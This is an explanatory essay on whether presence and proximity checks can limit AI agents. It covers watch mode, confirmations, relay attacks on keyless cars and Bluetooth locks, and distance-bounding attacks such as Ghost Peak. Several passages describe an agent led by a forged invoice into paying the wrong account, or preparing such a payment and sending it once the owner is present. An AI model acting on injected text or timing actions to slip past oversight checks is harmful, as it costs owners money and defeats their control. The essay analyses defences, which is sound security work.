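| An attacker copying everything the user did at another computer | All logged out by the seventh comparison |
| An attacker copying only some of it | 40% still logged in at the end |
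| An attacker who could hear the user but not see her | 15% still logged in after six comparisons |

When ZEBRA allowed one extra failure, the selective attackers lasted the whole session 45 per cent of the time. The attackers were two members of the research group who knew the system and had practised, so a casual snooper would probably do worse.

The weakness came from a decision meant to protect privacy. ZEBRA ignored the bracelet whenever nobody was using the computer, so the person at the keyboard controlled which moments the system compared. Huhta and colleagues call this tainted input, meaning that a security decision depends on data an attacker can influence. They suggest reading the bracelet continuously, so that the computer can lock when the wearer is evidently typing somewhere else. That would reduce privacy, and classifier mistakes could log out the real user.

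The attack also works only if the user is working at another device within the attacker's sight or hearing. This is common on a hospital ward but less so at home, where an owner who leaves her laptop is more likely to be doing something else, such as making coffee.

ZEBRA comes closer to satisfying premise 4 than a nearby phone does, because it compares what happens on the computer with the movements of the owner's hand. An agent's clicks would not match any hand movement, so a system like ZEBRA would either log the owner out whenever her agent worked or have to exclude the agent's clicks from the comparison. If it excluded those clicks, it would not limit them.

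### Watch mode and what replaced it

OpenAI's early browsing agent, Operator, had a watch mode meant to make sure that users were paying attention. According to *Introducing Operator*, it required close supervision on particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services. OpenAI's *o3 CUA system card* lists watch mode among the basic defences against prompt injection, alongside confirmations and refusals. OpenAI hoped that a watching user would notice if the agent followed a hostile instruction and would stop it.

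Software can't observe attention directly, so OpenAI's products used different signals to infer it. In ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, watch mode paused the work when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. In Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the user had to keep the sensitive tab active, and the agent would pause if she moved away, according to a statement apparently from OpenAI's security chief and reposted by the cryptocurrency company OKX.

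Both tests can be wrong in either direction. An owner who leaves the bank's tab open and looks at her phone passes the active-tab test, but one who watches closely without touching the device might fail a test based on activity. Neither test shows whether the owner would recognise a forged account number.

Having to watch an agent also removes much of the reason for using one. In Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us*, a tester asked Atlas to collect contact details from a week of email. A warning appeared that ChatGPT would work only while he viewed the tab, but he had wanted to do something else in the meantime. Willison's objection when Atlas came out was that its main defence against prompt injection seemed to him to be users carefully watching everything it did.

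Watch mode now seems to be gone. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that Atlas would close on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still describes watch mode, but it opens with a notice that the product is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has a cloud browser that runs on a remote computer. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* did not mention any requirement that the user watch the agent. Tasks continue after the user closes her computer or turns off her phone, and they pause when the agent needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

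OpenAI has moved from checking the user's attention on certain sites to asking the user to confirm certain actions. This is probably an improvement for the plumber's invoice, because the agent can ask the owner about the payment wherever she is, and her answer concerns premise 4. (Operator wouldn't have paid the plumber, because OpenAI had trained it to decline banking transactions.) But a confirmation covers only the steps that the agent recognises as consequential. In the tests for the o3 CUA system card, the agent asked for confirmation in 94 per cent of the cases where it should have, including all the financial transactions. A user who was watching could also notice the agent reading private messages, which it might never ask about.

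OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can work on a Mac whose owner has left. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported in May that users could send it tasks from a phone while the Mac's screen was off and locked. OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains that users must first enable this feature, which lets Codex unlock the Mac briefly for an active task while covering every display. If Codex detects input from the Mac's own keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again, and someone has to unlock it by hand before automatic unlocking can resume.

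This reverses the usual rule, because a touch during locked use reduces access. The reversal makes sense because a touch shows only that somebody is there, and the Mac needs user verification to tell the owner from an intruder. OpenAI still advises users to stay present for payments and for account and security settings, but it doesn't describe a check that they are present.

### Three hard cases

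Suppose the owner is asleep with her phone beside her, and the assistant pays the plumber at three in the morning. The phone is genuine and near, and its owner is with it, so the first three premises hold, but her presence doesn't support the fourth. Someone could even press her finger to a fingerprint sensor, which would show that the finger was hers but not that she was awake. Some face-recognition systems avoid this problem by checking that the user's eyes are open and looking at the screen.

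The payment may still be legitimate. If she signed a mandate the evening before allowing one payment of $240 to the plumber's saved account, she has authorised the payment even though she is asleep, and the same would be true if she were on a plane. For scheduled work, an earlier decision with clear limits is better evidence of what she wants than any signal that she is in the room.

In the second case, a child picks up the owner's unlocked tablet and tells the assistant to buy a game. The child is at the device, paying attention, and intends the purchase. The tablet verified the owner when she unlocked it ten minutes ago. If the tablet is the token device, premise 3 fails because its owner isn't with it. If the tablet relies instead on her watch, which she is wearing in the next room, premise 3 is true and only premise 4 fails.

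Asking for a fresh fingerprint before each purchase would stop the child, unless the owner had enrolled the child's finger to let him watch cartoons. In that case, the tablet would report a verified user, as the WebAuthn standard allows. A separate account for the child avoids this problem only if the family switches to it before handing over the tablet.

The third case is the most important for agents. The owner is at her laptop writing an email while the assistant, working in another window, opens a forged invoice and pays the wrong account. Almost every presence signal correctly indicates that she is there. She is typing, so somebody is at the device. She unlocked it with her fingerprint, her phone is in her pocket, and she is awake and looking at the screen. The first three premises clearly hold, but she did not make the payment and would not have agreed to it.

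The bank may mistake the agent's clicks for the owner's even when the sensors are working, nobody has attacked the presence signals, and she is using the product as its maker intended. OpenAI lists running a task in the background while the user keeps working elsewhere as a good use of Codex. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* found that Codex could control Mac apps in the background with its own cursor.

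Stricter versions of the same checks wouldn't help much. A shorter idle timeout wouldn't lock the laptop, because she keeps typing. A better fingerprint sensor would only confirm her identity, which the laptop has already verified. A rule like the one in Atlas would stop the payment, because the bank's tab isn't the active one, but it would also stop all the background work she wanted on that site. Even a deliberate key press is doubtful evidence of approval. If a confirmation box appears while she is typing, she may press Return to start a new paragraph and approve the payment instead.

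The operating system could at least track where each input came from. Codex already distinguishes local keyboard and pointer input from its own during locked use, and OpenAI says Codex can't approve security and privacy prompts on the computer. If an operating system applied the same distinction to every confirmation, an agent's click on "Pay" wouldn't count as the owner's.

That would establish who pressed the button, but premise 4 is about what she wants. The click alone doesn't show this, because an agent can click to do what she asked and she can click to approve something she hasn't read. Her request covers paying the plumber 240 dollars, but not the account number on this invoice. To find out whether she accepts it, the assistant has to interrupt her email and show her the payee and the amount. She should also have to answer with a gesture she wouldn't make by accident while typing,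 such as a fresh fingerprint scan.

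## Nearby devices as proof of presence, and relay attacks

Asking the owner for a fingerprint interrupts her, and people tend to turn off security measures that interrupt them often. *Zero-Interaction Authentication* (Corner and Noble, 2002) gives the example of Windows 2000, which made users log in again whenever a laptop woke from sleep. Most people who knew they could disable this did. Corner and Noble proposed having a small device on the user's wrist answer the laptop instead, so that she would rarely have to do anything.

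### Keeping the keys on the wrist

Corner and Noble were mainly concerned about stolen laptops. Encrypting the disk doesn't help much if the laptop keeps the decryption key after login, because a thief who takes the running machine gets the key too. They therefore kept a key needed for decryption on the token device.

In their design, the files in each folder share a file key. The laptop stores that file key on its own disk, but only in encrypted form, and the key that decrypts it never leaves the token. The system works as follows:

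1. The owner unlocks the token with a PIN, perhaps once a day, and confirms that it may serve this laptop.
2. The token and the laptop prove their identities to each other and agree on a session key, which encrypts all their later messages.
3. When a program needs a file, the laptop sends the encrypted file key to the token, which decrypts it and sends it back.
4. Once a second, the laptop sends a number n, encrypted with the session key, and the token returns n + 1, encrypted the same way.
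5. If three messages go unanswered, the laptop treats the owner as absent. It encrypts the file contents held in its memory and erases its file keys.
6. When the token comes back into range, the laptop fetches the keys again and restores its memory.

The confirmation in step 1 guards against a thief who uses a stolen laptop near one of the owner's colleagues. Without it, the colleague's token might decrypt any files that the colleague and the owner share.

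Fetching a key took 13.9 milliseconds on average, about as long as the disk took to find data. The laptop avoided most of this delay by reusing keys and requesting new ones while the disk was busy. Copying and compiling a large program took 9.3 per cent longer than on an unencrypted disk. Almost all of the extra time came from encryption, since a similar system with one fixed key was 9.28 per cent slower. Without the two shortcuts, the job took more than four times as long. Even with the shortcuts, a task that opened 1,000 folders in turn, and so needed 1,000 keys, was 91 per cent slower.

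The laptop could secure its largest file cache within five seconds of detecting that the owner had left, and restore it in just over six seconds. Corner and Noble thought five seconds was too short for a thief to seize the machine and extract anything. Their prototype used a handheld computer as the token because watches in 2002 were less powerful.

The laptop in this design can't read a file on its disk until the token supplies the key. In their slides, Corner and Noble describe earlier proximity devices as merely advisory, because the laptop could act without the token and an attacker could force it to. A product that only unlocks the screen when a phone comes near is also advisory in this sense.

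### Watches, cars and passkeys

Versions of the idea are now common. A Mac can unlock when its owner is nearby and wearing an Apple Watch. NCC Group (2022), a British security company, lists vehicles, door locks, phones, watches and laptops among the products that use Bluetooth to check that a trusted device is near.

Keyless cars work in a similar way. As Francillon, Danev and Capkun explain in *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*, the car sends a signal with a range of only a metre or two. A key in the driver's pocket picks up the signal and answers a cryptographic challenge, and the car opens. Another exchange inside the car lets the engine start.

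Passkeys use nearness more narrowly. To sign in on a computer using a passkey stored on her phone, the owner scans a QR code on the computer's screen with the phone. The phone then broadcasts a short Bluetooth message, which the computer listens for. The FIDO Alliance's *Proximity Exchange Protocol* (2026), a draft standard for this process, separates the proof that the devices are close from the channel that carries the sign-in messages, which can run over the internet.

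Besides the QR code scan, signing in requires the computer to receive a Bluetooth message from the owner's phone. Zhao (2023), in *Is the BLE advertisement message really necessary?*, asked on a developers' forum why the scan wasn't proof enough, since the phone's camera has to see the screen. But anyone can copy a QR code. A fraudster in another country could start signing in to the owner's bank, copy the code onto a fake web page and get her to scan it there. Without the Bluetooth check, her phone would approve the fraudster's session.

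Eight days after reporting that an attacker had got round this check and completed a passkey login from a distance, the security company Expel withdrew the claim in *An important update (and apology) on our PoisonSeed blog* (2025). According to its revised account, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the attacker had stolen a password and sent the user a QR code, but the evidence didn't show that the passkey step had succeeded.

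Some organisations still don't want to depend on the check. In *Hybrid transport opt-out and ability for verifiable proof*, Kniep (2025) asked the group behind WebAuthn to let high-risk employers refuse cross-device sign-in and get reliable proof that nobody had used it.

### Why a correct answer doesn't prove nearness

All these systems must check that a device is close, but cryptography alone can prove only that the device has the right key. Suppose the laptop and the owner's phone share a secret key K. The laptop sends a fresh random challenge C, and the phone calculates a response R from C and K. The table shows two such exchanges. In the first, the phone is on the desk. In the second, it is at the owner's office, eight kilometres away, and two attackers relay the messages between it and the laptop.

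| Step | Phone on the desk | Phone at the office, with a relay |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The laptop sends C | The laptop sends C |
| Outward journey | C reaches the phone directly | One attacker picks up C near the laptop and passes it to the other, who transmits it near the phone |
| Response | The phone calculates R from C and K | The phone calculates R from C and K |
| Return journey | R reaches the laptop directly | The attackers pass R back the same way |
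| Check | R is correct | R is correct |
| Result | The laptop unlocks for its owner | The laptop unlocks for the attacker beside it |

The attackers never learn K and forward every message unchanged. A longer key or a better cipher wouldn't stop them, because R depends on K and C, not on distance. Encrypting the whole exchange doesn't help either, since the attackers can forward messages they can't read. A fresh challenge each time prevents them from replaying an old answer, but they don't need to, because the real phone answers each new challenge.

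Measuring signal strength does not prevent relay attacks, even though radio signals weaken with distance. Juuti, Vaas and colleagues (2016) explain in *STASH* that the laptop measures the signal from the relay beside it rather than the signal from the phone.

Only the time the exchange takes necessarily differs between the two columns. Corner and Noble wrote in 2002 that their system's security depended on the short range of the radio link, that repeaters could extend that range, and that timing techniques could defeat such an attack.

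### Relays against cars and Bluetooth locks

In 2011, Francillon and colleagues published tests of keyless systems on ten car models from eight manufacturers. All ten were vulnerable to some form of relay attack. The researchers could open and start cars while the key was up to 50 metres away and out of sight. They attributed this to the cars assuming that any key they could communicate with was nearby.

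The researchers also measured how late a reply could be before the car rejected it. The limit ranged from 35 microseconds to tens of milliseconds, depending on the model. If the only delay were the one-way travel time of radio waves, the maximum relay distance would in theory range from 10 to 3,000 kilometres.

Time limits strict enough to detect a relay over 30 metres would often have locked owners out of their cars, because a key's response time varied by much more than the delay the relay added. Across the tested models, the gap between a key's fastest and slowest replies ranged from 11 to 436 microseconds, while the relay added about 0.12 microseconds in one direction.

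Two further findings also matter for computers. For safety, none of the tested cars stopped the engine when the key disappeared during a journey, so one successful relay was enough to drive away. Because the genuine key had answered, any log would have shown that the owner opened the car, and a bank's records would be just as misleading after a relayed login.

NCC Group demonstrated a relay attack on Bluetooth Low Energy, the version of Bluetooth that most phones and locks use to detect proximity. Its researchers unlocked a Tesla Model 3 while the paired phone was 25 metres away and out of Bluetooth range, according to iTnews' *BLE ‘relay attack’ bad news for Tesla, digital locks*. Fernick (2022), in *Technical Advisory*, reports that the relay added as little as 8 milliseconds to the round trip. The relay also worked on encrypted connections.

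Radio waves travel about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If distance alone had caused the delay, the phone would have been this much further away:

8 milliseconds × 300 kilometres per millisecond ÷ 2 = 1,200 kilometres

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. The phone was only 25 metres away, so nearly all of the 8 milliseconds must have been processing time in the relay.

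Bluetooth was not built to measure distance, so a lock that relies on it can accept a reply that arrives 8 milliseconds late, which is enough time for a radio signal to travel 1,200 kilometres and back. Paired devices exchange data at set intervals, typically 30 milliseconds or longer in these products, and a device often takes several intervals to reply. An extra 8 milliseconds goes unnoticed within that variation. The phone at the office, eight kilometres away, would add only about 0.05 milliseconds of travel time. To detect that, a laptop needs distance bounding, which uses hardware and a protocol designed for the purpose.

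Manufacturers had some warning. Bluetooth's proximity specification said in 2015 that a connection "should not be used as the only protection of valuable assets", as Fernick points out. Tesla replied to NCC Group that relay attacks were a known limitation of its passive entry system. The Bluetooth standards body also said it knew of the risk and was developing more accurate ways to measure distance.

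### Relays in 2025 and 2026

Relay attacks are still a practical problem. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) includes them in its survey of how thieves steal modern cars and repeats the diagnosis from 2011.

Measuring distance is not enough to prevent relay attacks if the car handles failed measurements badly. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a car that could measure how far away its owner's device was. When new measurements failed for a while, the car kept using the last good one, so a relay could still open it after the owner had walked away. Corner and Noble's laptop instead treated a lost signal as a sign that the owner had left. This rule sometimes locks out an owner whose radio link has dropped, but it is the right one for anything that protects money.

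Relays can also expose information without unlocking anything. Devices that have paired before reconnect automatically, and they respond differently to known devices than to unknown ones. Jangid, Engelmann and Lin (2026), in *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols*, show that someone who relays these messages between a house and a passing phone could learn whether the phone belongs to the household. They recommend distance checks and responses that look the same to everyone. The Bluetooth and Wi-Fi standards bodies acknowledged the findings and agreed with the proposed changes, but devices already in homes won't benefit until manufacturers adopt them.

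The evidence on passkeys is more reassuring. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, reviewed the known attacks and found none that worked remotely unless the attacker had first compromised the victim's system. One attack on the QR-code process needs no malware, but the attacker must be within Bluetooth range and get the victim to use a fake page. The Bluetooth check therefore rules out most potential fraudsters, but not those nearby.

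### Keeping the token quiet

Some defences work on the token instead of the lock. A relay needs the token to respond, so owners can reduce the risk by blocking its responses when they aren't using it. Francillon and colleagues suggested a metal-lined case for the key, or a switch that disconnects its battery. Fernick recommends that a phone stop unlocking things automatically after it has been still for more than a minute. This protects a phone on a bedside table, but it would also stop a phone on a desk from keeping the laptop beside it unlocked.

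STASH, which Juuti and colleagues built, uses a phone's motion sensors to record its recent turns and stretches of travel. The phone responds to a gate or door only if the record matches a route that the owner normally takes there. Otherwise it asks her to confirm that she has arrived. The researchers tested it with phones fixed to bicycles, on 20 routes in Espoo and Oxford that took 6 to 12 minutes each. It suits longer trips, such as cycling home to a locked gate, better than short walks, such as from the kitchen to a laptop.

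### Lost, stolen and borrowed tokens

A thief who has the token doesn't need a relay to make it seem near, because they can bring it to the laptop. Corner and Noble argued that this should be rare, because people lose a watch less often than something they carry and put down, and because the daily PIN means that a stolen token soon stops working. A thief who takes both the watch and the laptop before then can still read the files.

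Phones are more exposed than watches, because people leave them on tables and lend them to each other. One way to reduce this risk is Walk-Unlock, which recognises its owner's walk. It wrongly rejects the owner 0.2 per cent of the time, so someone who sits down at her laptop 20 times a day would be locked out about once every 25 days, which seems tolerable. Imitators succeed 4.55 per cent of the time, which is more worrying if the system allows repeated attempts. If each attempt were independent, an imitator would have about a 37 per cent chance of getting in at least once in ten tries, so the system should require a PIN after a few failures.

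Shrestha and colleagues assume that something else already prevents relays, while Juuti and colleagues assume that nobody has stolen the phone. An owner worried about both relays and theft needs both kinds of protection, and neither stops someone from using the laptop while she and her phone are in the next room.

### What nearness does about an agent

Suppose the owner sets the earlier rule that her assistant may pay bills only while her phone is beside the laptop. The table shows how this rule applies to several ways she could lose money.

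| What happens | Where is her phone? | Does the rule block the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the laptop to another town and asks the assistant for a transfer | With her, far away | Yes |
| The thief has an accomplice near her with a relay | With her, far away | No |
| Someone with her stolen password sends the assistant a request while she is at work | With her, far away | Yes |
| A housemate types a request while she is in the next room | Near the laptop | Probably not, since Bluetooth passes through walls |
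| The assistant reads a forged invoice while she writes an email | Near the laptop | No |
| The assistant moves money out of savings to cover a bill | Near the laptop | No |

Unlike a distant attacker, an agent on the laptop doesn't have to make her phone appear near, because it already is. Perfect distance measurement would change the second row and perhaps the fourth, but not the last two.

The rule delays losses from hostile text without making them much less likely. If she is at her laptop for eight hours a day, the rule would block two-thirds of attacks that came at random times and could work only at that moment. But a forged invoice stays in her mailbox until the assistant opens it. If the assistant works only when she is near, it will read the invoice then. If it may read mail at any time but pay only in her presence, it can prepare the payment overnight and send it when she sits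 down at her laptop.

Malware on the laptop can wait in the same way. Berladskyy and Aßmuth describe an attack in which a malicious program gets between the browser and the device that holds the passkey. The attack succeeds only if the user is there to complete the sign-in. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) reports that earlier formal analysis could not prove the passkey protocols secure against malware on the user's machine. Corner and Noble acknowledged a similar limit. They aimed to protect a laptop from people who could get hold of it or come near it, and left network attacks to other defences.

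Unlike a simple screen lock, their design would stop an agent from opening files while the owner was out, even if the agent went badly wrong, because the token holds the keys. That would limit how much it could copy or delete before she came back, but it would also prevent the overnight work that many people want an agent for. Corner and Noble noted that background programs could not continue without the token, and suggested fixed beacons to stand in for the user in secure buildings. An old phone left beside the laptop to keep an agent working would serve as such a beacon, but the laptop would also unlock its files for a burglar.

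Since each folder has its own key, a token could in principle treat folders differently. For example, it could release the key for "House bills" whenever she is near, but require a tap before releasing the one for her tax returns. But a request for a folder's key looks the same whether she or the assistant opened the folder. The token would have to rely on the laptop's operating system to report which program made the request, or else require her approval every time.

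Requiring a tap on the token also helps against relays. Fernick recommends that makers of Bluetooth locks either measure distance properly or require the user to do something on the phone before the lock opens. A relay can forward the phone's reply but can't perform that action, and neither can an agent that controls only the laptop.

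## Measuring distance and comparing surroundings

Requiring a tap stops a relay, but it also interrupts the owner, which token devices were meant to avoid. Two kinds of defence try to detect relays without involving the owner. Distance bounding uses signal travel time to set an upper limit on how far away a device is. Co-presence detection compares what two devices sense around them, such as background noise or nearby Wi-Fi networks, to decide whether they are together.

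### From travel time to distance

Suppose the laptop sends a challenge and starts a timer. The signal travels a distance d to the phone at the speed of light, c. The phone takes some time to process it, and the reply travels the same distance back. The whole exchange takes:

t(round trip) = 2d/c + t(processing)

A reflection or a relay can make the signal's path longer than the straight line between the devices, but nothing can make the signal travel faster than light. Solving for d therefore gives an upper limit:

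d ≤ c × (t(round trip) − t(processing)) ÷ 2

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. The formula halves the round-trip time, so an error of one nanosecond changes the calculated distance by 15 centimetres. If the phone is two metres away, the signals spend about 13 nanoseconds in the air.

The laptop's distance calculation also has to account for the time the phone takes to process the challenge. Among the car keys that Francillon and colleagues measured, even the most consistent varied its reply time by 11 microseconds, enough to change the calculated distance by 1,650 metres. Conti and Lal (2018) write in *Context-based Co-presence Detection Techniques* that, for this reason, distance bounding has to run at the lowest possible layer of a device's communication system, which makes it hard to add to ordinary phones.

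Jangid and colleagues express the same rule as a time limit of 2 × (maximum distance)/c plus the time allowed for processing. For a maximum distance of two metres and 100 nanoseconds of processing, the limit is about 113 nanoseconds. A device that replied instantly could meet that limit from 17 metres away, so a generous processing allowance weakens the guarantee.

### Exchanging one bit at a time

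Encrypting a message takes far longer than the signal's journey, so distance-bounding protocols do the cryptography before or after the part they time. Brands and Chaum proposed the original protocol in 1993. In a basic version, the laptop and the phone do the following:

1. The phone picks n random secret bits and commits to them, which means it sends a value that fixes its choice without revealing it.
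2. The laptop sends one random bit. The phone compares it with its next secret bit and immediately returns 0 if they are the same or 1 if they differ.
3. They repeat this n times, and the laptop times each reply.
4. The phone reveals its secret bits and signs a record of every challenge and reply. The laptop checks the record, the commitment and the times.

A relay attacker beside the laptop has no time to consult a distant phone between a challenge and its reply. The attacker can guess the reply and be right half the time, or send the phone a guessed challenge in advance and learn the secret bit from its reply. In the second case, the phone signs a record containing the guessed challenge, which matches the real one only half the time. Either way, the attacker's chance of passing all n rounds is (1/2)^n.

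In Hancke and Kuhn's 2005 protocol, the laptop and the phone exchange fresh random numbers, and each uses them with the shared key to calculate two rows of n bits. In each round, the laptop's challenge selects a row, and the phone returns the next bit from it. The protocol has no signature at the end, suits cheap devices, and lets the laptop tolerate a few replies garbled by noise.

Asking the phone in advance helps an attacker more when there is no signed record. Half the time, the attacker guesses the right row and gets the right answer. The other half, the attacker has a bit from the wrong row and must guess the answer, and that guess is right half the time. The chance of success in each round is therefore 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4, and over n rounds it is (3/4)^n.

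| | Brands and Chaum | Hancke and Kuhn |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's chance in one round | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Attacker's chance over 32 rounds | About 2 in 10 billion | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Rounds needed to reach 2 in 10 billion | 32 | 78 |

A chance of 1 in 10,000 is the same as the chance of guessing a four-digit PIN on the first try. That is tolerable if the laptop locks after a few failures. If it doesn't, a relay that tried once a second would succeed in under three hours on average.

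### Dishonest devices

Those odds apply to what Conti and Lal call mafia fraud, in which an outsider relays messages between two honest devices. In distance fraud, the phone itself makes the distance appear shorter than it is.

A dishonest phone in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol knows both rows of bits, so it can send each reply before the challenge arrives. The rows match in half the rounds, and the phone guesses correctly in half of the rest, so it succeeds in three-quarters of rounds. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, the right reply depends on a challenge the phone hasn't received, so it succeeds in only half of rounds. Conti and Lal also describe terrorist fraud, in which a distant user helps an accomplice near the laptop. With Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the user could send the accomplice both rows without giving away the key.

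An owner has little reason to deceive her own laptop, but an employee might if company rules allowed an agent to work only while he was at his desk. Malware on a phone might also try to deceive the laptop. Many practical systems don't protect against such deception. In secure Wi-Fi ranging, each device reports its own timestamps, so *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (2026) assumes that both devices are honest and notes that falsifying the measurement would otherwise be trivial. A phone that overstated its reply time by 50 nanoseconds would appear 7.5 metres nearer.

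### Ultra-wideband ranging

Phones and cars can measure travel time with ultra-wideband radio (UWB), which typically uses a band about 500 megahertz wide. A band this wide allows pulses of about two nanoseconds. An attacker who tried to read a pulse and send it on early could gain at most two nanoseconds, or less than 60 centimetres.

UWB devices don't exchange single bits as Brands and Chaum proposed. They send packets containing a long sequence of pulses that both devices calculate from a shared key. An attacker can't predict the sequence, so they can't send it ahead of time. The devices usually exchange three messages, which gives two overlapping round trips and cancels most of the error from their clocks. The distance is approximately:

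d = c/4 × (round trip 1 + round trip 2 − reply time 1 − reply time 2)

The UWB standard has a low-rate mode with fewer, stronger pulses and a high-rate mode with many weak ones. The receiver can read each pulse in the low-rate mode but usually not in the high-rate mode, which Apple and Samsung chose for their phones. In the high-rate mode, it instead looks for the moment when the whole incoming signal best matches the expected sequence.

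Reflections complicate distance measurement. If the owner's phone is in her pocket, a signal that bounces off a wall may be stronger than the one that comes straight through her coat. Only the direct signal gives the right distance, so the receiver also searches for a weaker match shortly before the strongest one. It then has to determine whether that earlier match is the direct signal or noise.

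### Ghost Peak and later attacks

In *Ghost Peak*, Leu, Camurati and colleagues (2021) exploited this search to make devices appear closer. Their equipment cost about 65 dollars and sat roughly 30 centimetres from one of the devices. It waited for the first packet of a measurement and then, without needing the key, transmitted a random sequence on top of a later packet. The receiver sometimes mistook the resulting noise for an early copy of the real signal.

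The researchers tested pairs of devices placed 5 to 15 metres apart indoors, with nothing between them.

| Devices | Largest reduction | Measurements reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Two iPhones | 12.45 m | 4.08% |
| AirTag and iPhone | 9.09 m | 4.25% |
| iPhone and Qorvo chip | 8.13 m | 3.09% |
| iPhone and NXP SR150 chip | 9.68 m | 2.15% |
| iPhone and HomePod mini | 9.01 m | 2.10% |
| iPhone and NXP SR040 chip | 4.80 m | 1.87% |

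Under the formula above, the reduction in measured distance depends on which message is interfered with. Interfering with the third message shortens one round trip, and this removed up to about 5 metres from the measured distance. Interfering with the second shortens both round trips, because the device that receives it early also replies early, and this removed up to about 10 metres.

Four per cent is a high success rate for an attack on a lock. Leu and colleagues say that gates are typically allowed to accept a false measurement about once in a million tries. If a laptop unlocked after a single short reading, an attacker with a 4 per cent chance each time would have about a 56 per cent chance of getting in within 20 readings. If the laptop required three short readings in a row, and the readings were independent, the attacker's chance of passing any given three would be about 1 in 16,000.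 The readings may not be independent, since the success rate between two iPhones rose to 7.7 per cent for part of the test.

One of Apple's tools for app developers already ignored any distance that differed by more than a metre from the median of the last 11 readings, but it didn't apply this filter to other companies' devices. Leu and colleagues caution that a door or car has to respond quickly, and that a key in a moving pocket produces similar jumps in measured distance.

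The attack shortens the measured distance by only a few metres, so it can't make a phone at the owner's office appear to be in her home. It is dangerous when she is in the garden, or at another table in a café where she has left her laptop.

Later work found fixes and new attacks. *Resilient Random Time-hopping Reply against Distance Attacks in UWB Ranging* (2024) repeated the Ghost Peak attack on a Qorvo chip, with 10,000 attempts in each setting. The attack succeeded 60.67 per cent of the time in a weak setting and 0.3 per cent in a stronger one. When the devices randomly varied the timing of their replies so that the attacker couldn't target the replies, the attack never succeeded.

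In *Time for Change*, Anliker, Camurati and Čapkun (2023) attacked distance measurement through the devices' clocks. When two devices exchange only two messages, the one that sent the first has to correct for the difference between their clocks. With a reply time of one millisecond, an error of one part in a million in that correction changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. By causing larger errors, the researchers made commercial ultra-wideband (UWB) chips report 0 metres instead of 10. They calculated that a draft of the next UWB standard would have let attackers shorten the measured distance by over 90 metres, and they proposed a countermeasure.

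An attacker can also jam new measurements so that the system keeps using an old distance. *UWBAD* (2024) does this with off-the-shelf chips, and the testers in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* did it to their car.

According to *Secure Ranging with IEEE 802.15.4z HRP UWB* (2023), earlier work had shown that the low-rate mode could resist all distance-shortening attacks on the radio signal, but the security of the high-rate mode was still an open problem. In *Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation via Cross-Correlation under Narrow-Band Conditions*, Anliker, Coppola and colleagues (2026) credit that 2023 paper with showing how to secure high-rate systems too. An owner can't easily find out whether her phone includes such a fix, because every maker whose chips Leu and colleagues tested kept its detection method secret.

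Both devices also need UWB hardware. The UWB products that Leu and colleagues listed in 2021 included phones, watches, speakers, tags and cars, but no laptops.

### Bluetooth Channel Sounding

Bluetooth is attractive for measuring distance because nearly every laptop has it. In 2024, version 6.0 of the Bluetooth standard added Channel Sounding, a way to do this. Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth® Channel Sounding* promises centimetre-level accuracy and built-in protection against attacks on ranging. Chips that support it are available, and *Interference-Aware Tone Selection for Bluetooth Channel Sounding* (2026) cites documentation from the chipmakers Silicon Laboratories and Nordic Semiconductor.

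Channel Sounding can measure distance in two ways. Phase-based ranging sends steady tones at several frequencies and measures each tone's phase, its position in the wave's cycle, after the round trip. If the frequency changes by Δf and the phase by Δφ, the distance is:

d = c × Δφ ÷ (4π × Δf)

Phase-based ranging can be very precise, but phase repeats after every full cycle. With tones one megahertz apart, a phone at 155 metres gives the same readings as one at 5 metres. *On the Security of Carrier Phase-based Ranging* (2016) shows that an attacker can exploit this by changing the phase to reduce the measured distance to any value. *Analog Physical-Layer Relay Attacks with Application to Bluetooth and Phase-Based Ranging* (2022) demonstrates a relay that extended the Bluetooth connection and adjusted the phase of each tone passing through it to shorten the measured distance.

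The other method times a packet's round trip, as UWB does, but in a band only one or two megahertz wide. In the slower mode, the part of the signal that carries one bit lasts a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres. The signal also changes smoothly, so its current slope shows roughly what it will do next. Anliker and colleagues used this in their 2026 paper to build a filter that makes a signal look as if it arrived earlier. If x(t) is the signal and x′(t) its slope, then for a short time Δt:

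x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt × x′(t)

The filter doesn't need to decode any bits. In simulations, it advanced the signal by about 60 nanoseconds, which the researchers convert to 18 metres. By the round-trip formula, advancing the messages in one direction would gain an attacker only about 9 metres, so gaining the full 18 would require advancing them in both directions.

Bluetooth's designers had expected attacks of this general kind. Secure configurations of Channel Sounding must calculate a score that indicates whether someone has tampered with the signal. In November 2025, Bluetooth SIG disclosed another attack, which amplifies part of each bit, and added a test for it (*Bluetooth Core 6.2 Improves Performance, Protects Against Amplitude-Based Ranging Attacks*, 2025). According to Anliker and colleagues, the new test works well against amplification but not against their filter. The filter's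 effect on the scores looked so much like ordinary noise that a threshold strict enough to catch it would also reject many legitimate measurements.

Nobody has yet shown the filter working over the air against a commercial device. Anliker and colleagues built a prototype, but they connected it by cable to laboratory equipment and simulated the Bluetooth receiver. A real attacker would also have to follow Bluetooth's rapid changes of channel, which the researchers consider feasible but did not attempt. Using both ranging methods together makes an attack harder, but the researchers don't think it reliably prevents one, because their filter should also affect the tones.

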